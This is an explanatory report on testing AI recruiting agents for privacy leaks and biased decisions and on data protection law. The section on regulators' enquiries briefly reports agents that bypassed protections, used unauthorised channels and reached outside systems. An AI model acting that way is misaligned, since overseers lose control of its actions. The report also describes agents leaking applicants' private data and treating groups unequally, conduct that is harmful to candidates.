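| Shao and colleagues, 2024 | Wrote the final message in 493 cases | Nine, including GPT-4, Claude 3 and Llama 3 | 21–39% of cases |
| Zharmagambetov and colleagues, 2025 | Completed 246 web tasks | Six, from the GPT-4, Llama 3 and Claude 3.5 families | 10–46% of tasks |
| Mireshghallah and colleagues, 2025 | Wrote messages for 10 invented people, about 46 tasks each | Eight, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4 | 15–69% of facts leaked at least once in five runs |
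| *CI-Work*, 2026 | Handled workplace requests | Several, including DeepSeek-R1 and Grok-3 | Violation rates of 16–51% |
| Staab and colleagues, 2026 | Completed 5,873 tasks in 986 sequences | Six, including GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.8 Flash | 11–32% of tasks; 47–87% of sequences |
| Guo and colleagues, 2026 | Completed 936 tasks across 11 applications | Eight, including GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash | 33–94% of tasks |

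These percentages are not comparable across rows. Gemini 3.8 Flash leaked on about 11% of tasks in the test by Staab and colleagues, and on 94% in the test by Guo and colleagues. Guo and colleagues made their test hard on purpose. They reworded ordinary requests to make an agent more likely to overshare, for instance by asking for a self-contained briefing, and kept only the tasks on which another agent had already leaked. The 94% is therefore a stress-test result and does not show how often an agent would leak in ordinary use.

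An agent can complete its task and still leak private information. Guo and colleagues tested twelve combinations of model and software, and all of them completed at least 93% of the tasks, including those that leaked on nearly every task. In *CI-Work*, models that passed on more of the necessary facts also tended to leak more (a moderate correlation of about 0.4). Part of the difficulty is choosing among details of the same kind. When GPT-5 wrote to a financial aid office in *CIMemories*, it shared 82% of the financial facts the office needed, but over five runs it also leaked 14% of the financial facts the office had no reason to see.

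The agents that Guo and colleagues tested protected obvious secrets best. On average, they leaked 17% of credit card details and 29% of US social security numbers, but 77% of booking details and 85% of personal preferences. Everyday details can matter a great deal in recruitment, where a preference for shorter hours may reveal that a candidate is caring for a sick parent.

Instructing agents to respect privacy has had mixed results. In *AgentDAM*, a longer prompt cut GPT-4o's leakage from 36% of tasks to 9%, while task success fell from 46% to 42%. When Staab and colleagues added a privacy instruction, the share of tasks without a privacy violation changed by at most 3.2 percentage points, and for Gemini 3.8 Flash it fell. The *AgentDAM* prompt listed the categories of information the test counted as sensitive and included worked examples, which may explain much of the difference. An employer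 writing a similar prompt could cover only the kinds of sensitive information it had anticipated.

### Whether newer models leak less

Some newer models leak less private information than older ones, but there is no steady improvement. In the test by Guo and colleagues, Claude Opus 5 and GPT-6 Astra had the lowest leakage, at 33% and 37% in their better configurations. Two other models from 2026, Grok 4.6 and Kimi K3, leaked on between 87% and 93% of the same tasks. The ranking of models can also change with the test. Gemini 3.8 Flash leaked more often than the older Gemini 3.1 Pro in Guo and colleagues' test, but less often in the one by Staab and colleagues.

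OpenAI's models also did not improve steadily in *CIMemories*. GPT-5 at least sometimes leaked 25% of the facts it should have withheld, compared with 39% for the earlier o3 and 15% for the still older GPT-4o. GPT-4o shared the fewest necessary facts of all the models, so its low figure partly reflects how little it shared overall.

Evidence is mixed on whether letting a model reason at length before it answers reduces leaks. Mireshghallah and colleagues found that it did in a comparison of two Qwen models. *Loose Lips* (Sharma, Hussain and colleagues, 2026) found slightly more leaks with reasoning when smaller Qwen models conversed with another agent (2.2% against 1.8% without it for one pair), but the reasoning versions also shared more of the information the task required. Training models to avoid leaks looks more promising. *It Takes Two* (2026) reports that a small model leaked about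 26% of facts across 48 *CIMemories* tasks before such training and under 5% after.

The software around the model also affects how often it leaks private information. Claude Opus 5 leaked on 33% of tasks in Claude Code and on 44% in OpenClaw, so an employer cannot rely on a supplier's result for the model alone.

### From one message to two hundred

A leak rate that looks small for one message can be serious over a whole recruiting round. Suppose an agent has a 1% chance of leaking something in each message and sends 200 messages. If a leak in one message doesn't change the chance of a leak in another, the chance that all 200 are clean is 0.99^200, or about 13%, which leaves about an 87% chance of at least one leak. To bring the chance of any leak below 5%, the rate would have to fall to roughly one leak in 3,900 messages.

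Small tests can easily miss a low leak rate. An agent that leaks in 1% of messages would show no leaks in a 50-message test about 60% of the time. An assessor would need about 300 messages in a row without a leak to be 95% confident that the rate was below 1%, and those messages would have to resemble the agent's real work.

It is sometimes a fair approximation to treat leaks on different tasks as independent. Gemini 3.8 Flash completed 89.5% of the tasks set by Staab and colleagues without a leak, and a typical sequence had six different tasks. If leaks were independent, about 51% of sequences would have no leak (0.895^6). The actual figure was 53%.

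The formula greatly overestimates how many new leaks will be found by repeating the same tasks. Claude Opus 5, running in Claude Code, leaked on 32.5% of Guo and colleagues' tasks in the first run. If each repeat had been independent, with the same chance of a leak, 86% of tasks would have leaked at least once in five runs, but only 46% did. Some tasks evidently caused leaks almost every time and others almost never. An assessor with time for 500 runs will therefore usually learn more from 500 different cases than from 100 cases run five times each, though some repeats are needed to find leaks that occur only occasionally.

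Leaks are also not independent when they share a cause. If all 200 messages use one template, and there is a 1% chance that the agent has copied the doctor's note into it, the chance of any leak is only 1%, but a leak would reach all 200 recipients. The expected number of leaks is two in both examples, so an employer that knew only this average could not tell whether to prepare for a few separate mistakes or one large breach.

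The risk to one person also grows as the agent does more tasks for her. In *CIMemories*, GPT-5 leaked 0.1% of the facts about a person after one task and 9.6% after 40. When the researchers ran every prompt five times, the figure reached 25.1%, because the model leaked different facts each time. Sharma and colleagues found up to three times as much leakage after six turns of conversation as after one, which is a reason to test the recruiting agent on a full exchange with a candidate and not just its opening email.

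### What the tests miss

Tests are most reliable where everyone agrees about the norm, partly because their designers remove disputed cases. For *CIMemories*, GPT-5 judged each fact from the viewpoints of a person who guards privacy strictly, one who weighs the benefits and drawbacks of sharing, and one who is largely unconcerned. The researchers scored a fact only when all three viewpoints agreed. Each invented person had about 147 facts, of which an average of 84 were clearly wrong to share in a given task and 7 were clearly necessary. The remaining 56 or so, more than a third, were not scored. *Mitigating Over-Personalization in LLMs via Structured Memory* (2026) reports that the public version of the data lacks many labels, which makes the results hard to reproduce.

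People still disagree about some of the remaining cases. Guo and colleagues used a similar filter, and a human annotator then accepted 94% of the facts marked as private. The annotator thought that hotel staff could reasonably learn some of a guest's preferences, and that a scholarship committee might need a detailed academic record. Recruitment has many such borderline cases. One candidate may want the manager to know that she has another job offer, while another would feel betrayed if the manager were told. Norms also differ between countries, and *PrivacyLens* covers only those of the United States.

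A leakage rate does not measure how serious a leak is. Guo and colleagues count a task as leaked whether the agent revealed a hotel preference or a criminal record, so an agent with a lower rate could still do more harm. The tests also use invented people and mostly involve a single agent. Most look for disclosure to the wrong recipient, so a recruiting agent could search a patients' forum, record a probable diagnosis and still score well if it never shared the diagnosis with the wrong person.

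An employer can fill some of these gaps with its own cases. It can ask applicants, recruiters and managers separately what they would expect the agent to pass on. It can then leave the cases where they disagree out of the main score and report them on their own. Data protection law settles some of those disagreements. For the rest, the employer has to choose a rule, and the test can then show only whether the agent follows it.

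## Meeting data protection duties

Data protection law requires the employer to decide before launch what the recruiting agent may do with personal information, and to be able to justify that decision to a regulator. The main law in the EU is the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). The UK kept its own version, the UK GDPR, when it left the EU, and amended it through the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025. The law firm Stevens & Bolton notes that neither the 2025 Act nor the EU AI Act expressly addresses agents, so employers have to work out how general duties apply to them.

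The UK regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), published its early views on agents in January 2026. Inside Privacy's *ICO shares early views on agentic AI data protection* notes that they are not formal guidance, but they cover most of what an employer has to settle before launch.

### A controller and a lawful basis

Every use of personal information needs a controller, the organisation that decides why and how to use it. A processor handles the information on the controller's behalf. The employer is normally the controller for its own vacancies, and the agent's supplier is its processor. But a supplier that also uses the applications to improve its model is a controller for that use, because it is pursuing its own purpose.

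An AI agent can't be a controller or a processor. In *Data protection and privacy risks*, the main chapter of the January report, the ICO rejects the idea that agents are legal entities, even if organisations try to blame them for errors. An employer may not control everything its agent does, but it decides whether to deploy the agent and how much risk to accept. The roles become harder to assign when one company's agent hands work to another's, which the ICO lists among the new risks.

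The controller then needs a lawful basis. The EU GDPR lists six, and the UK has added a seventh for certain public-interest purposes such as preventing crime. A private employer would probably rely on legitimate interests, which is on both lists. It would have to identify a real interest, such as filling the post, show that the processing is necessary for that interest, and weigh it against the applicants' interests and rights. Consent is a poor fit, because someone who wants the job may not feel free to refuse. The result of the weighing can vary from person to person. An applicant expects the employer to read her CV, while a candidate the agent found through a web search may never have heard of the employer.

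The GDPR requires a further legal condition for processing special category data, which includes information about health, ethnicity and religion. An employer can often keep health data out of an ordinary database by leaving out the health field, but an agent can infer an illness from a gap in a CV without being asked. The ICO therefore expects organisations to assess whether an agent could infer such data. If it could, they must either have a valid condition and tell people about the possibility, or restrict the agent technically. The ICO acknowledges that explicit consent will be hard to obtain unless people have a genuine choice. In recruitment, restricting the agent is more realistic because a diagnosis should not affect how candidates are ranked, although the employer may need some health information to adapt an interview, or other sensitive data to check for bias.

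### Purpose limitation and open-ended goals

Purpose limitation is the hardest data protection principle to apply to agents. Article 5 of the GDPR requires a controller to collect personal data for "specified, explicit and legitimate purposes" and not to use it later in ways incompatible with them. An employer can check conventional software against the purpose before launch because a programmer has written down each step, but an agent chooses many of its steps while it works. An agent told to find the best person for a job could search a patients' forum, ask a former manager about sick leave or reopen an earlier unsuccessful application, and each step would arguably serve that goal.

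An employer could try to cover every possibility with a purpose such as "recruitment and related activities". The ICO warns against this. Such a purpose tells applicants almost nothing, and it gives an assessor no basis for calling any particular search excessive. The ICO wants a specified purpose for each stage of processing instead. For the recruiting agent, an employer might write:

| Stage | Purpose | What the agent may use | What falls outside |
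|---|---|---|---|
| Search | Find people whose professional profiles match the vacancy | Named professional networks | Patients' forums, personal social media |
| Screening | Compare applicants with the published requirements | CVs and application forms | Health details, earlier applications |
| Scheduling | Agree an interview time | Contact details and free times | Reasons for being unavailable |
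| References | Confirm facts with referees the applicant named | Job titles and employment dates | Sick leave, people she did not name |

Drawing these lines makes the agent less flexible. It could no longer match a rejected applicant from March to a vacancy in June unless the employer had provided for that. The law allows some reuse, but the controller has to consider the link between the old and new purposes, the setting in which it collected the information, the information's sensitivity, the consequences for the person, and the safeguards. An applicant might well expect the employer to consider her for a similar post, but she would be less likely to expect an analysis of which career gaps predict resignation. Staff can weigh these points before a planned reuse. If the agent starts the reuse halfway through a task, they can do so only if the software makes it stop and ask.

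The ICO is still looking for good practice on this point. Its call for evidence on agents, opened on 8 October 2026, asked for real examples of how organisations judge whether a new purpose is compatible with the old one. Rijo (2026), in *UK ICO puts 30 questions to AI agent builders before November 20*, counted 30 requests for evidence across six themes, including eight on transparency but only three on fairness and purpose limitation.

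Under data minimisation, a controller may use only the information necessary for its purpose. The people the ICO consulted disagreed about how to apply this to agents. Many wanted an organisation or user to decide in advance what an agent can access for each purpose, and some suggested widening access once the agent had proved reliable. Others preferred wider access from the start, since context helps an agent learn and perform better. The ICO accepts that access matters to performance but rules out giving an agent information "just because it might be useful in the future".

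It compares its proposed controls to least privilege, which means giving an agent only the data and tools its task requires. Instructions alone did not stop every leak in *GapLeak*, so an employer that doesn't want an agent to open old payroll files should remove the agent's access to them.

### Notices, rights and the impact assessment

Employers must tell applicants who is using their information, why, and what rights they have. This duty also covers people who never applied. If the agent takes a candidate's details from a website, the employer generally has to inform her within a month, or in its first message to her if that comes sooner. The law makes an exception where this would take disproportionate effort, but an employer that can send a candidate a job advert would struggle to rely on it, because it could send a privacy notice the same way. Failing to tell people, which the ICO calls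 "invisible processing", prevents them from using their other rights.

Those rights include obtaining a copy of the information and correcting errors, and agents can make both difficult. The ICO gives the example of a lettings company whose agent judges a prospective tenant on incorrect information. A future agent might draw on a vast number of sources and add its own inferences, making the original mistake hard to trace. The recruiting agent that misread 2012 as 2021 could leave the error in its memory, the ranking and a message to the manager, so correcting the applicant's record would still leave other copies of the error in place.

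An employer that expects its processing of personal data to pose a high risk to people's rights must carry out a data protection impact assessment before the processing starts. In it, the employer describes the processing and its purposes, assesses whether the processing is necessary and proportionate, and sets out the risks and the measures against them. If a high risk remains, the employer must consult the regulator before launch. A recruiting agent that evaluates and rejects people will almost certainly need an assessment, since Article 35 requires one for extensive automated evaluation that leads to significant decisions.

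When an agent can depart from its intended workflow, the assessment should cover every action it could take, including using tools it isn't supposed to need, and should contain the results of privacy tests. The employer should revise the assessment when the supplier changes the model or a recruiter connects a new mailbox. Informal use may be harder to catch. The ICO warns that staff who experiment with agents can soon be processing personal information in unanticipated ways, and that some agents exist only for a single task, so a data protection officer will find it difficult to keep track of them.

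### When the agent decides alone

Rejecting an applicant without human involvement also falls under Article 22 of the EU GDPR, which restricts decisions that software makes alone and that have legal or similarly significant effects. The regulation's recitals, which explain its aims, give online recruitment without human intervention as an example. The UK replaced Article 22 with Articles 22A to 22D in February 2026. Howes Percival's *ICO sounds note of caution on agentic AI* describes the change as a relaxation, which is true for most kinds of data.

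The United States regulates privacy mainly through state laws and federal laws for particular sectors. Most general state privacy laws exclude job applicants, but California's includes them. The California Privacy Protection Agency has added regulations on automated decisions about jobs, housing, credit, education and health care. Businesses that already automate these decisions have until 1 January 2027 to comply.

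| | EU | UK | California |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | Bans these decisions, with exceptions | Allows them with safeguards | Allows them with prior notice and a right to opt out |
| Legal ground | A contract makes the decision necessary, a law authorises it, or the person explicitly consents | Almost any lawful basis, including legitimate interests | None needed in advance |
| Special category data | Requires explicit consent or a substantial public interest, plus safeguards | Remains tightly restricted, with explicit consent as the main route | No equivalent ban, but a risk assessment is necessary |
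| What an applicant can do | Ask for a human, respond and contest the decision | The same | Opt out, with exceptions, and ask how the system was used |

Under EU law, the employer could not rely on legitimate interests to let the agent reject applicants on its own, but it might argue that automation was necessary for entering into a contract. The EU's data protection authorities accepted in 2018 guidelines that this could cover the first sift of tens of thousands of applications, but the argument would be much weaker for two hundred. A UK employer could rely on legitimate interests if it told applicants about the decisions and gave them a way to respond, reach a human and contest the result. It would largely lose that option if the decision rested even partly on special category data. An agent that infers an illness and ranks the applicant lower could therefore bring the employer under the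 stricter UK rule without anyone noticing.

California instead exempts employers from offering an opt-out from a hiring system if they use it only to assess ability to do the job, and if it works for that purpose and does not unlawfully discriminate. They must still give notice and answer access requests. California also requires businesses to keep their use of personal information reasonably necessary and proportionate to its purpose, so an agent with an open-ended goal raises a similar problem there.

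All three sets of rules depend on what a human contributes to a decision. The UK test is whether human involvement was "meaningful". California requires a person who knows how to interpret the output, reviews it along with other relevant information, and has the authority to change the decision. The EU Court of Justice held in *SCHUFA* (2023) that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender draws strongly on it. By the same reasoning, an agent's ranking of candidates could count as the decision even though a recruiter formally makes the choice.

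If an agent shortlists ten of 200 candidates, a recruiter who studies the shortlist carefully may still have had no meaningful part in rejecting the other 190. LinkedIn advertises that customers of its hiring agent review far fewer profiles, and candidates whose profiles nobody opens are the most likely to have received an automated decision. An assessor should therefore check what the recruiter saw before each rejection.

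The EU rule may also loosen. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed amendments to the GDPR in a package called the digital omnibus. One would allow an automated decision that is necessary for a contract even if a human could have made it. In July, the UK Government's *Data regulation in the age of AI and other data‑intensive technologies* (2026) still described the package as a proposal. An employer should confirm that the amendment has become law before relying on it, and otherwise follow the existing Article 22.

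### Enquiries and commitments so far

The regulators' main 2026 documents on agents contain no finding that a named company broke data protection law. The ICO has come closest to enforcement by making enquiries. DIGIT's *ICO Secures Better Data Protection from AI Developers* (2026) reports that the ICO questioned OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and the UK's AI Security Institute about recent tests and deployments. Some agents had reportedly bypassed protections, used unauthorised communication channels and accessed outside systems such as Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models. Richard Nevinson, the ICO's director of technology regulation, said that autonomy "is not an excuse for poor compliance".

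On the same day, 8 October, the ICO announced that ten developers had made or promised changes to their data practices. The changes concern the underlying models and include clearer information and stronger ways for people to exercise their rights. An eleventh company, xAI, was originally in the programme. *ICO secures data changes from 10 AI developers, turns to AI agents* (Stan, 2026) reports that the ICO paused that work after opening a formal investigation into xAI's chatbot Grok. *Major AI Firms Pledge Data Protection Changes Following ICO Push* (Poireault, 2026) reports that the investigation concerns personal data and harmful sexualised images. A formal investigation is more serious than an enquiry, but neither is a finding, and this investigation isn't about agents.

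The ICO's call for evidence closed on 20 November and is not binding, but it may matter to employers because the ICO will use the answers in a statutory code on AI and automated decisions. The ICO takes such a code into account when it enforces the law (Rijo, 2026, *UK ICO gives AI agent firms until November 20 to submit evidence*).

The ICO has also acted jointly with the UK regulators for competition, financial services and communications, through the Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum (DRCF). The DRCF's *Protecting people and businesses in an agentic economy* (2026), published on 30 October, sets out how existing rules apply to the personal agents that consumers use. On 16 November the DRCF (2026) wrote to ministers about the regulators' joint work and what they expect of firms. *Latest Agentic Score* (Loosemore, 2026) quotes the DRCF's complaint in that letter that, although some firms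 had engaged early, others had not been consistently open with all the relevant regulators. When Meta launched its Muse agent in the UK eight days later, the competition regulator, the CMA (2026), repeated that the usual consumer protection rules applied and noted that agents also had implications for data protection.

Ireland's Data Protection Commission, which supervises several global technology companies on behalf of the whole EU, has gone further in stating what the law forbids. Its *DPC statement on AI agents, other personalised intelligence tools and AI model* (2026), issued on 4 December, disclosed that several companies had planned to train models on private messages that their agents or similar tools could access. The regulator told them that this would not comply with the GDPR, and they committed not to do it. Several also made commitments about special category data, and talks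 on that continue. The statement names no company and is not a formal decision.

These commitments cover training and do not settle what an agent may read while doing its job. The Commission's concern about people who write to an agent's user applies there too. Applicants and referees who email the employer may not know that an agent reads the mailbox. The employer should tell them, and should check whether its supplier's contract allows training on those messages.

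### Whether existing law is enough

Regulators argue that data protection duties apply to organisations and to what they do with information, whatever technology they use. The ICO's *AdTech 3.0* (2026), a report on online advertising, concludes that agents and language models "don't create a new set of data protection requirements" in that field, although they change how organisations must apply the existing ones. An example from recruitment gives this view some support. The GDPR's rules on purpose and minimisation already cover an agent that forwards a doctor's note to the interviewing manager, and a special law on agents would add little.

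Existing law has also had some effect before harm occurred. The Irish regulator persuaded companies to drop a planned use of private messages without new powers.

But much of this shows only that the law applies to agents. Whether the law is enough depends on whether organisations can comply in practice and whether anyone can tell when they haven't. The ICO says it is unclear which technical measures will let an agent achieve its goal while using only appropriate information. It doubts whether organisations will be able to monitor growing numbers of agents, and suggests that they may need other agents to do it. It also says that splitting work among specialised agents can improve accuracy but make it harder to see which data they used, and that people may be unable to see messages between agents. In its call for evidence, the ICO accepts that "policy alone" can't solve many of these problems.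 It has also told the government that current ways of training models make compliance difficult.

In its July call for evidence, the government acknowledged "tensions" between agents and existing data rules, and asked whether resolving them would require more guidance, targeted changes or fundamental reform. It asked about both gaps in protection and unnecessary barriers to innovation, so reform could make the duties stricter or looser.

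Critics could add that individual rights are weak protection for someone who doesn't know that an agent has handled her data. A rejected applicant can ask for a copy of her file, but she has to suspect a problem first, and keeping a log detailed enough to answer her request creates another store of personal information. A commitment to a regulator also doesn't give her a ruling she could rely on.

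The existing duties are demanding but workable for a recruiting agent with fixed stages and a short list of data sources. They are much harder to apply to a personal assistant that can read a whole mailbox and receives a new goal every day. The supplier cannot specify in advance every purpose for which the assistant will use the messages. A user acting purely in private life is exempt from the GDPR, but the supplier is not. The people whose messages the assistant reads may have no relationship with the supplier and no reason to look for its privacy notice.

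## Testing an agent for biased decisions

A biased rejection looks like any other, so an assessor has to compare it with what the agent did, or would have done, for someone else. Researchers have made many such comparisons with language models that judge CVs. But most of their evidence comes from single answers, and few researchers have followed an agent through a whole task.

### Where bias enters an agent's work

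Some bias comes from the model, which learns associations between groups and jobs from its training text. *Can AI Judge You?* (2026), an audit of hiring models in an Indian setting, warns that models asked to invent candidates may keep leaving out surnames linked to disadvantaged castes. But such associations do not always affect decisions. In the audit, the models showed little or no bias on average when they matched people against a clear job description.

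The search for candidates can exclude people before any ranking starts. *Applied and Filtered* (2026) traces seven stages at Barcelona's public employment agency, from the employer's vacancy to the finished shortlist. Staff had no standard search keywords and kept no record of the ones they chose. The agency also could not see how the search platform matched and ranked people. When a recruiting agent picks the keywords instead, its choices can exclude people too. If it searches for "recent graduates", it will find few people over fifty, however fairly it ranks them.

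An agent may also guess who would be interested in a job. In *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026), six models played job seekers reading adverts. For adverts with subtly exclusionary language, the models gave the lowest interest scores when playing Black job seekers, about 6.8 out of 10 for both women and men. If an agent made similar guesses and wrote only to candidates it expected to reply, it could invite fewer Black candidates.

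The choice of tool matters for a similar reason. *BiasBusters* (2025) found that models favour some tools over others that do the same job, partly because of their position in the list of available tools. This is harmless if the tools are two calendars, but if they are two professional networks with different members, the choice affects which people the agent finds.

Researchers have studied ranking the most, but an agent can also treat candidates unequally after ranking them. It might write a warmer message to one candidate, send her a second reminder or offer her more interview times. *Bias in the Tails* (2026) examines CV summaries written by models and finds that the evaluative wording can depend on the candidate's name, with effects in extreme cases that do not show up in averages. A recruiter who reads only the summaries could get different impressions of two CVs that differ only in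 the name.

An agent's memory can carry bias from one vacancy to the next. In *How Implicit Bias Accumulates and Propagates in LLM Long-term Memory*, Ma, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested six models with three kinds of memory system over 100 turns of everyday questions. They rewrote some questions to include a prejudiced remark, such as a user blaming a setback on a particular group. Every 20 turns, they tested the agent's decisions, such as salary estimates, using scenarios from a set of 3,776. Bias grew over time and spread to unrelated subjects. Because the researchers planted the remarks, the experiment does not show how quickly this happens in ordinary use. But a recruiter's complaint in March that returning parents never stay could plausibly affect the agent's ranking of candidates in June.

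### Preferences that do not concern groups

Agents also have systematic preferences unrelated to age, sex or race, such as favoring the first option they see. In *A Cue's Hidden Price* (2026), shopping agents chose the first-listed product in 56.3% of 14,976 trials, compared with the 50% expected if they had no preference, and in about 65% when the products were otherwise similar. *Magentic Marketplace* (2025) reports a stronger effect in a simulated market, where agents accepted the first offer they received 60–100% of the time and almost never the third. A business's position in the search results mattered less. *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?* (2025) found that the effect of position differed widely between models, so an employer cannot correct for it with one fixed adjustment.

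An agent that favors the first option in a list makes unreliable decisions, but this does not disadvantage any group if the order is random. The preference can become bias when the order is correlated with group membership. For example, an alphabetical list puts surnames common in some ethnic groups near the end, and a list in order of arrival may disadvantage applicants who apply late because of caring duties.

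The order in which an agent sees the candidates can also distort a test for bias. If the assessor always lists the man first, a preference for the first option will look like a preference for men. *Small Changes, Big Impact* (2026), which tested 18 models on anonymised CVs with subtle cultural markers, therefore ran each comparison in both orders and averaged the results. But averaging can hide a preference for the first option, because an agent that always picks the first CV will choose the woman half the time, as will an agent that judges both CVs carefully and finds them equal. The assessor should report the results for each order as well as the average.

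### Paired tests

In a paired test, the assessor gives the agent two applications that differ only in a signal of group membership. Economists developed the method by sending fictitious CVs to employers. In a well-known 2004 experiment, applicants with distinctively White names received 50% more callbacks than those with distinctively Black names. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (Gao, Jiang and Yan, 2026) applied the method to fourteen language models.

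For the recruiting agent, a paired test could run as follows:

1. Write applications for a real vacancy, including plenty of borderline ones. An agent will probably accept the strongest applicants and reject the weakest whatever their names.
2. Make a copy of each application and change only the group signal, using several different names for each group.
3. Run the agent on each version separately, with its real instructions and tools but in a sealed copy of the employer's systems. Clear its memory between runs.
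4. Record what the agent does at every step: whether it finds the candidate, where it ranks her, what it writes and how often it follows up.
5. Repeat the runs, with the other candidates in a different order each time.

The assessor then counts the pairs in which the two versions received different decisions, because only these pairs can show the direction of any bias. Gao and colleagues used McNemar's test for this. Let *b* be the number of pairs in which only the White-named applicant got a callback, and *c* the number in which only the Black-named applicant did. The test statistic is (|*b* − *c*| − 1)² / (*b* + *c*), and a value above 3.84 would occur less than 5% of the time by chance. For GPT-3.5-turbo, *b* was 953 and *c* was 443, so the statistic was about 186. The gap in callback rates was (953 − 443) / 24,024, or 2.12 percentage points. If only 100 pairs had received different decisions,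 the split would have to be at least 61 to 39 for the statistic to exceed 3.84.

It is hard to choose names that signal only race. Morla, Bellibatlu and colleagues (2026), in *AgentFairBench*, found that the names they used also suggested social class, so a name test cannot fully separate the two. Wilson and Caliskan (2024), in *Gender, Race, and Intersectional Bias in Resume Screening via Language Model Retrieval*, found that the results also depended on how common the names were. Either White or Black names could come out ahead in most cases, depending on how the researchers matched names for frequency.

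Testing for age bias needs a different signal, such as a graduation date. An earlier date also suggests more experience, so the assessor has to keep the relevant experience equal.

The test is still necessary when names are removed from applications. In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) added a college affiliation to anonymised CVs. Models favoured applicants linked to Howard University and Morehouse College, which are historically Black institutions, over those linked to Georgetown and Emory. Prestige or region may explain part of the difference, but an assessor should still include indirect signals of race in the test.

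### Outcome audits and the four-fifths rule

An outcome audit uses the agent's real decisions. For each group, the assessor divides the number of people selected by the number considered, then divides that selection rate by the highest group's rate. Under the four-fifths rule, US federal agencies generally treat a result below 0.8 as evidence of adverse impact, meaning a substantially worse outcome for one group. A low ratio doesn't prove that the employer broke the law, because the requirement that caused it may be necessary for the job.

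The ratio ignores the number of applicants, so assessors often add a test of statistical significance. The usual one divides the difference between the two selection rates by its standard error:

*z* = (*p*₁ − *p*₂) / √[*p*(1 − *p*)(1/*n*₁ + 1/*n*₂)]

Here *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the two selection rates, *n*₁ and *n*₂ are the numbers of applicants, and *p* is the selection rate for both groups combined. A *z* of 1.96 or more would occur by chance less than 5% of the time, counting differences in either direction. Suppose the agent selects 40 of 200 women and 72 of 240 men. The rates are 20% and 30%, the combined rate is 25.5% and the standard error is 0.042, so *z* is about 2.4. The same rates give a different answer in a small recruiting round:

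| Women selected | Men selected | Ratio | *z* | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 of 200 | 72 of 240 | 0.67 | 2.4 | Fails the rule; chance is an unlikely explanation |
| 4 of 20 | 9 of 30 | 0.67 | 0.8 | Fails the rule; could easily be chance |
| 1,700 of 10,000 | 2,000 of 10,000 | 0.85 | 5.5 | Passes the rule; chance is a very unlikely explanation |

In the small round, selecting one more woman would raise the ratio to 0.83, and the agent would pass. But a *z* of 0.8 does not show that the agent is unbiased, because 50 applicants are too few to detect any but a very large difference. The US regulation, as quoted in *The four-fifths rule is not disparate impact* (2022), allows for both problems. Smaller differences can still count if they are statistically and practically significant, and if the numbers are too small to be reliable, agencies may consider results over a longer period or from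 similar uses elsewhere.

*Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (2026), an audit of data from the hiring-software company pymetrics, counts adverse impact only when the ratio is below 0.8 and *z* is at least 1.96. Requiring both avoids false alarms in small rounds, but it would clear the agent in the last row of the table. An assessor should report both figures and, if only one meets its threshold, explain why.

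The ratio also depends on which outcome the assessor counts. If an early filter keeps 90% of women and 98% of men, the ratio of those rates is 0.92 and the filter passes comfortably, even though it rejects women five times as often as men.

Small differences at each stage of hiring can add up to a large one. Suppose an agent draws up a longlist, cuts it to a shortlist and then chooses whom to interview. At each stage, half the men get through but only 45% of the women, a ratio of 0.9. Of 1,000 men, 125 reach an interview, compared with about 91 of 1,000 women. The overall ratio is 0.9³, or 0.73, so the process as a whole fails even though each stage passes. An auditor therefore has to follow applicants from beginning to end. Even then, the audit will miss people the agent never found, who aren't counted among those considered.

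Outcome audits measure what happened to real applicants, but a difference between groups may have causes other than the agent, such as different qualifications. Paired tests isolate the effect of an applicant's apparent group, but only for invented applicants. An employer with enough applicants should use both.

### Why one run cannot reveal a rate

One run produces only one decision on each application, which is too little to estimate how often the agent would accept it. Suppose an agent would shortlist a man in 60% of runs and a woman with an identical CV in 40%. In a single run of the pair, it will treat them alike 48% of the time, shortlisting both or neither. It will prefer the man 36% of the time and the woman 16% of the time. An assessor who ran the pair once would therefore have a 64% chance of missing the bias or getting its direction wrong.

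An agent's decision on a borderline application can change when the same test is repeated. Gao and Jiang (2026), in *When Hiring Becomes Agent-Mediated*, tested a procedure in which an employer's agent questions a candidate's agent before deciding whether to advance the application. They ran it three times on 191 borderline applications. The decision changed between runs for 28 applications with GPT-5.5 and for 21 with Claude Opus 4.7. As in privacy tests, repeating runs does not replace testing a wide range of cases.

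Comparing several groups at once can also make an unbiased agent look biased. Random variation alone makes the gap between the highest and lowest of six scores larger than the gap between two. Morla and colleagues show that it is about 2.25 times as large on average if the scores follow a normal distribution. An early draft of their paper reported substantial bias because the spread across six groups was about 2.4 times the difference between two repeat runs, but nearly all of that ratio came from comparing six scores with two. The correct comparison is with the spread across six repeats of the same application.

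### When fairness measures conflict

Equal selection rates are one measure of fairness. Another is equal opportunity, which *Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring* (2026) measures as the difference between the groups in the share of suitable people selected. An agent can meet either standard without meeting the other.

Suppose 60 of 200 women and 120 of 240 men are qualified for a post, and the agent shortlists 80% of the qualified people in each group and nobody else. Qualified women and men have the same chance of being shortlisted, but the agent selects 48 women and 96 men, which is 24% of all the women and 40% of all the men, a ratio of 0.6. To raise the women's rate to 40% while still taking 80% of the qualified women, the agent would have to add 32 unqualified women. If it instead cut the men's rate to 24%, it would shortlist fewer than half of the qualified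 men.

More testing cannot remove this conflict, because it comes from the different shares of qualified people. Those shares may also reflect old prejudice if they are based on the employer's past hiring decisions. The employer should choose its measure and decide who counts as qualified before it sees the results.

### Harm that an average hides

An agent can select women and men at the same rate, and Black and White applicants at the same rate, while still disadvantaging Black men. Suppose there are 100 applicants in each of four groups, and the agent selects 20 Black men, 40 Black women, 40 White men and 20 White women. The selection rate is 30% for each race and each sex, so the ratio of selection rates is 1.0 for both race and sex. But Black men are half as likely to be selected as Black women or White men. Wilson and Caliskan found a similar pattern in their tests, where models preferred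 other groups to Black men in up to 100% of cases.

Combining results from different positions can hide bias. If an agent favours men for engineering jobs and women for office jobs, the two biases may cancel out in the total. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* therefore recommends analysing each position separately, although this leaves fewer applicants in each analysis.

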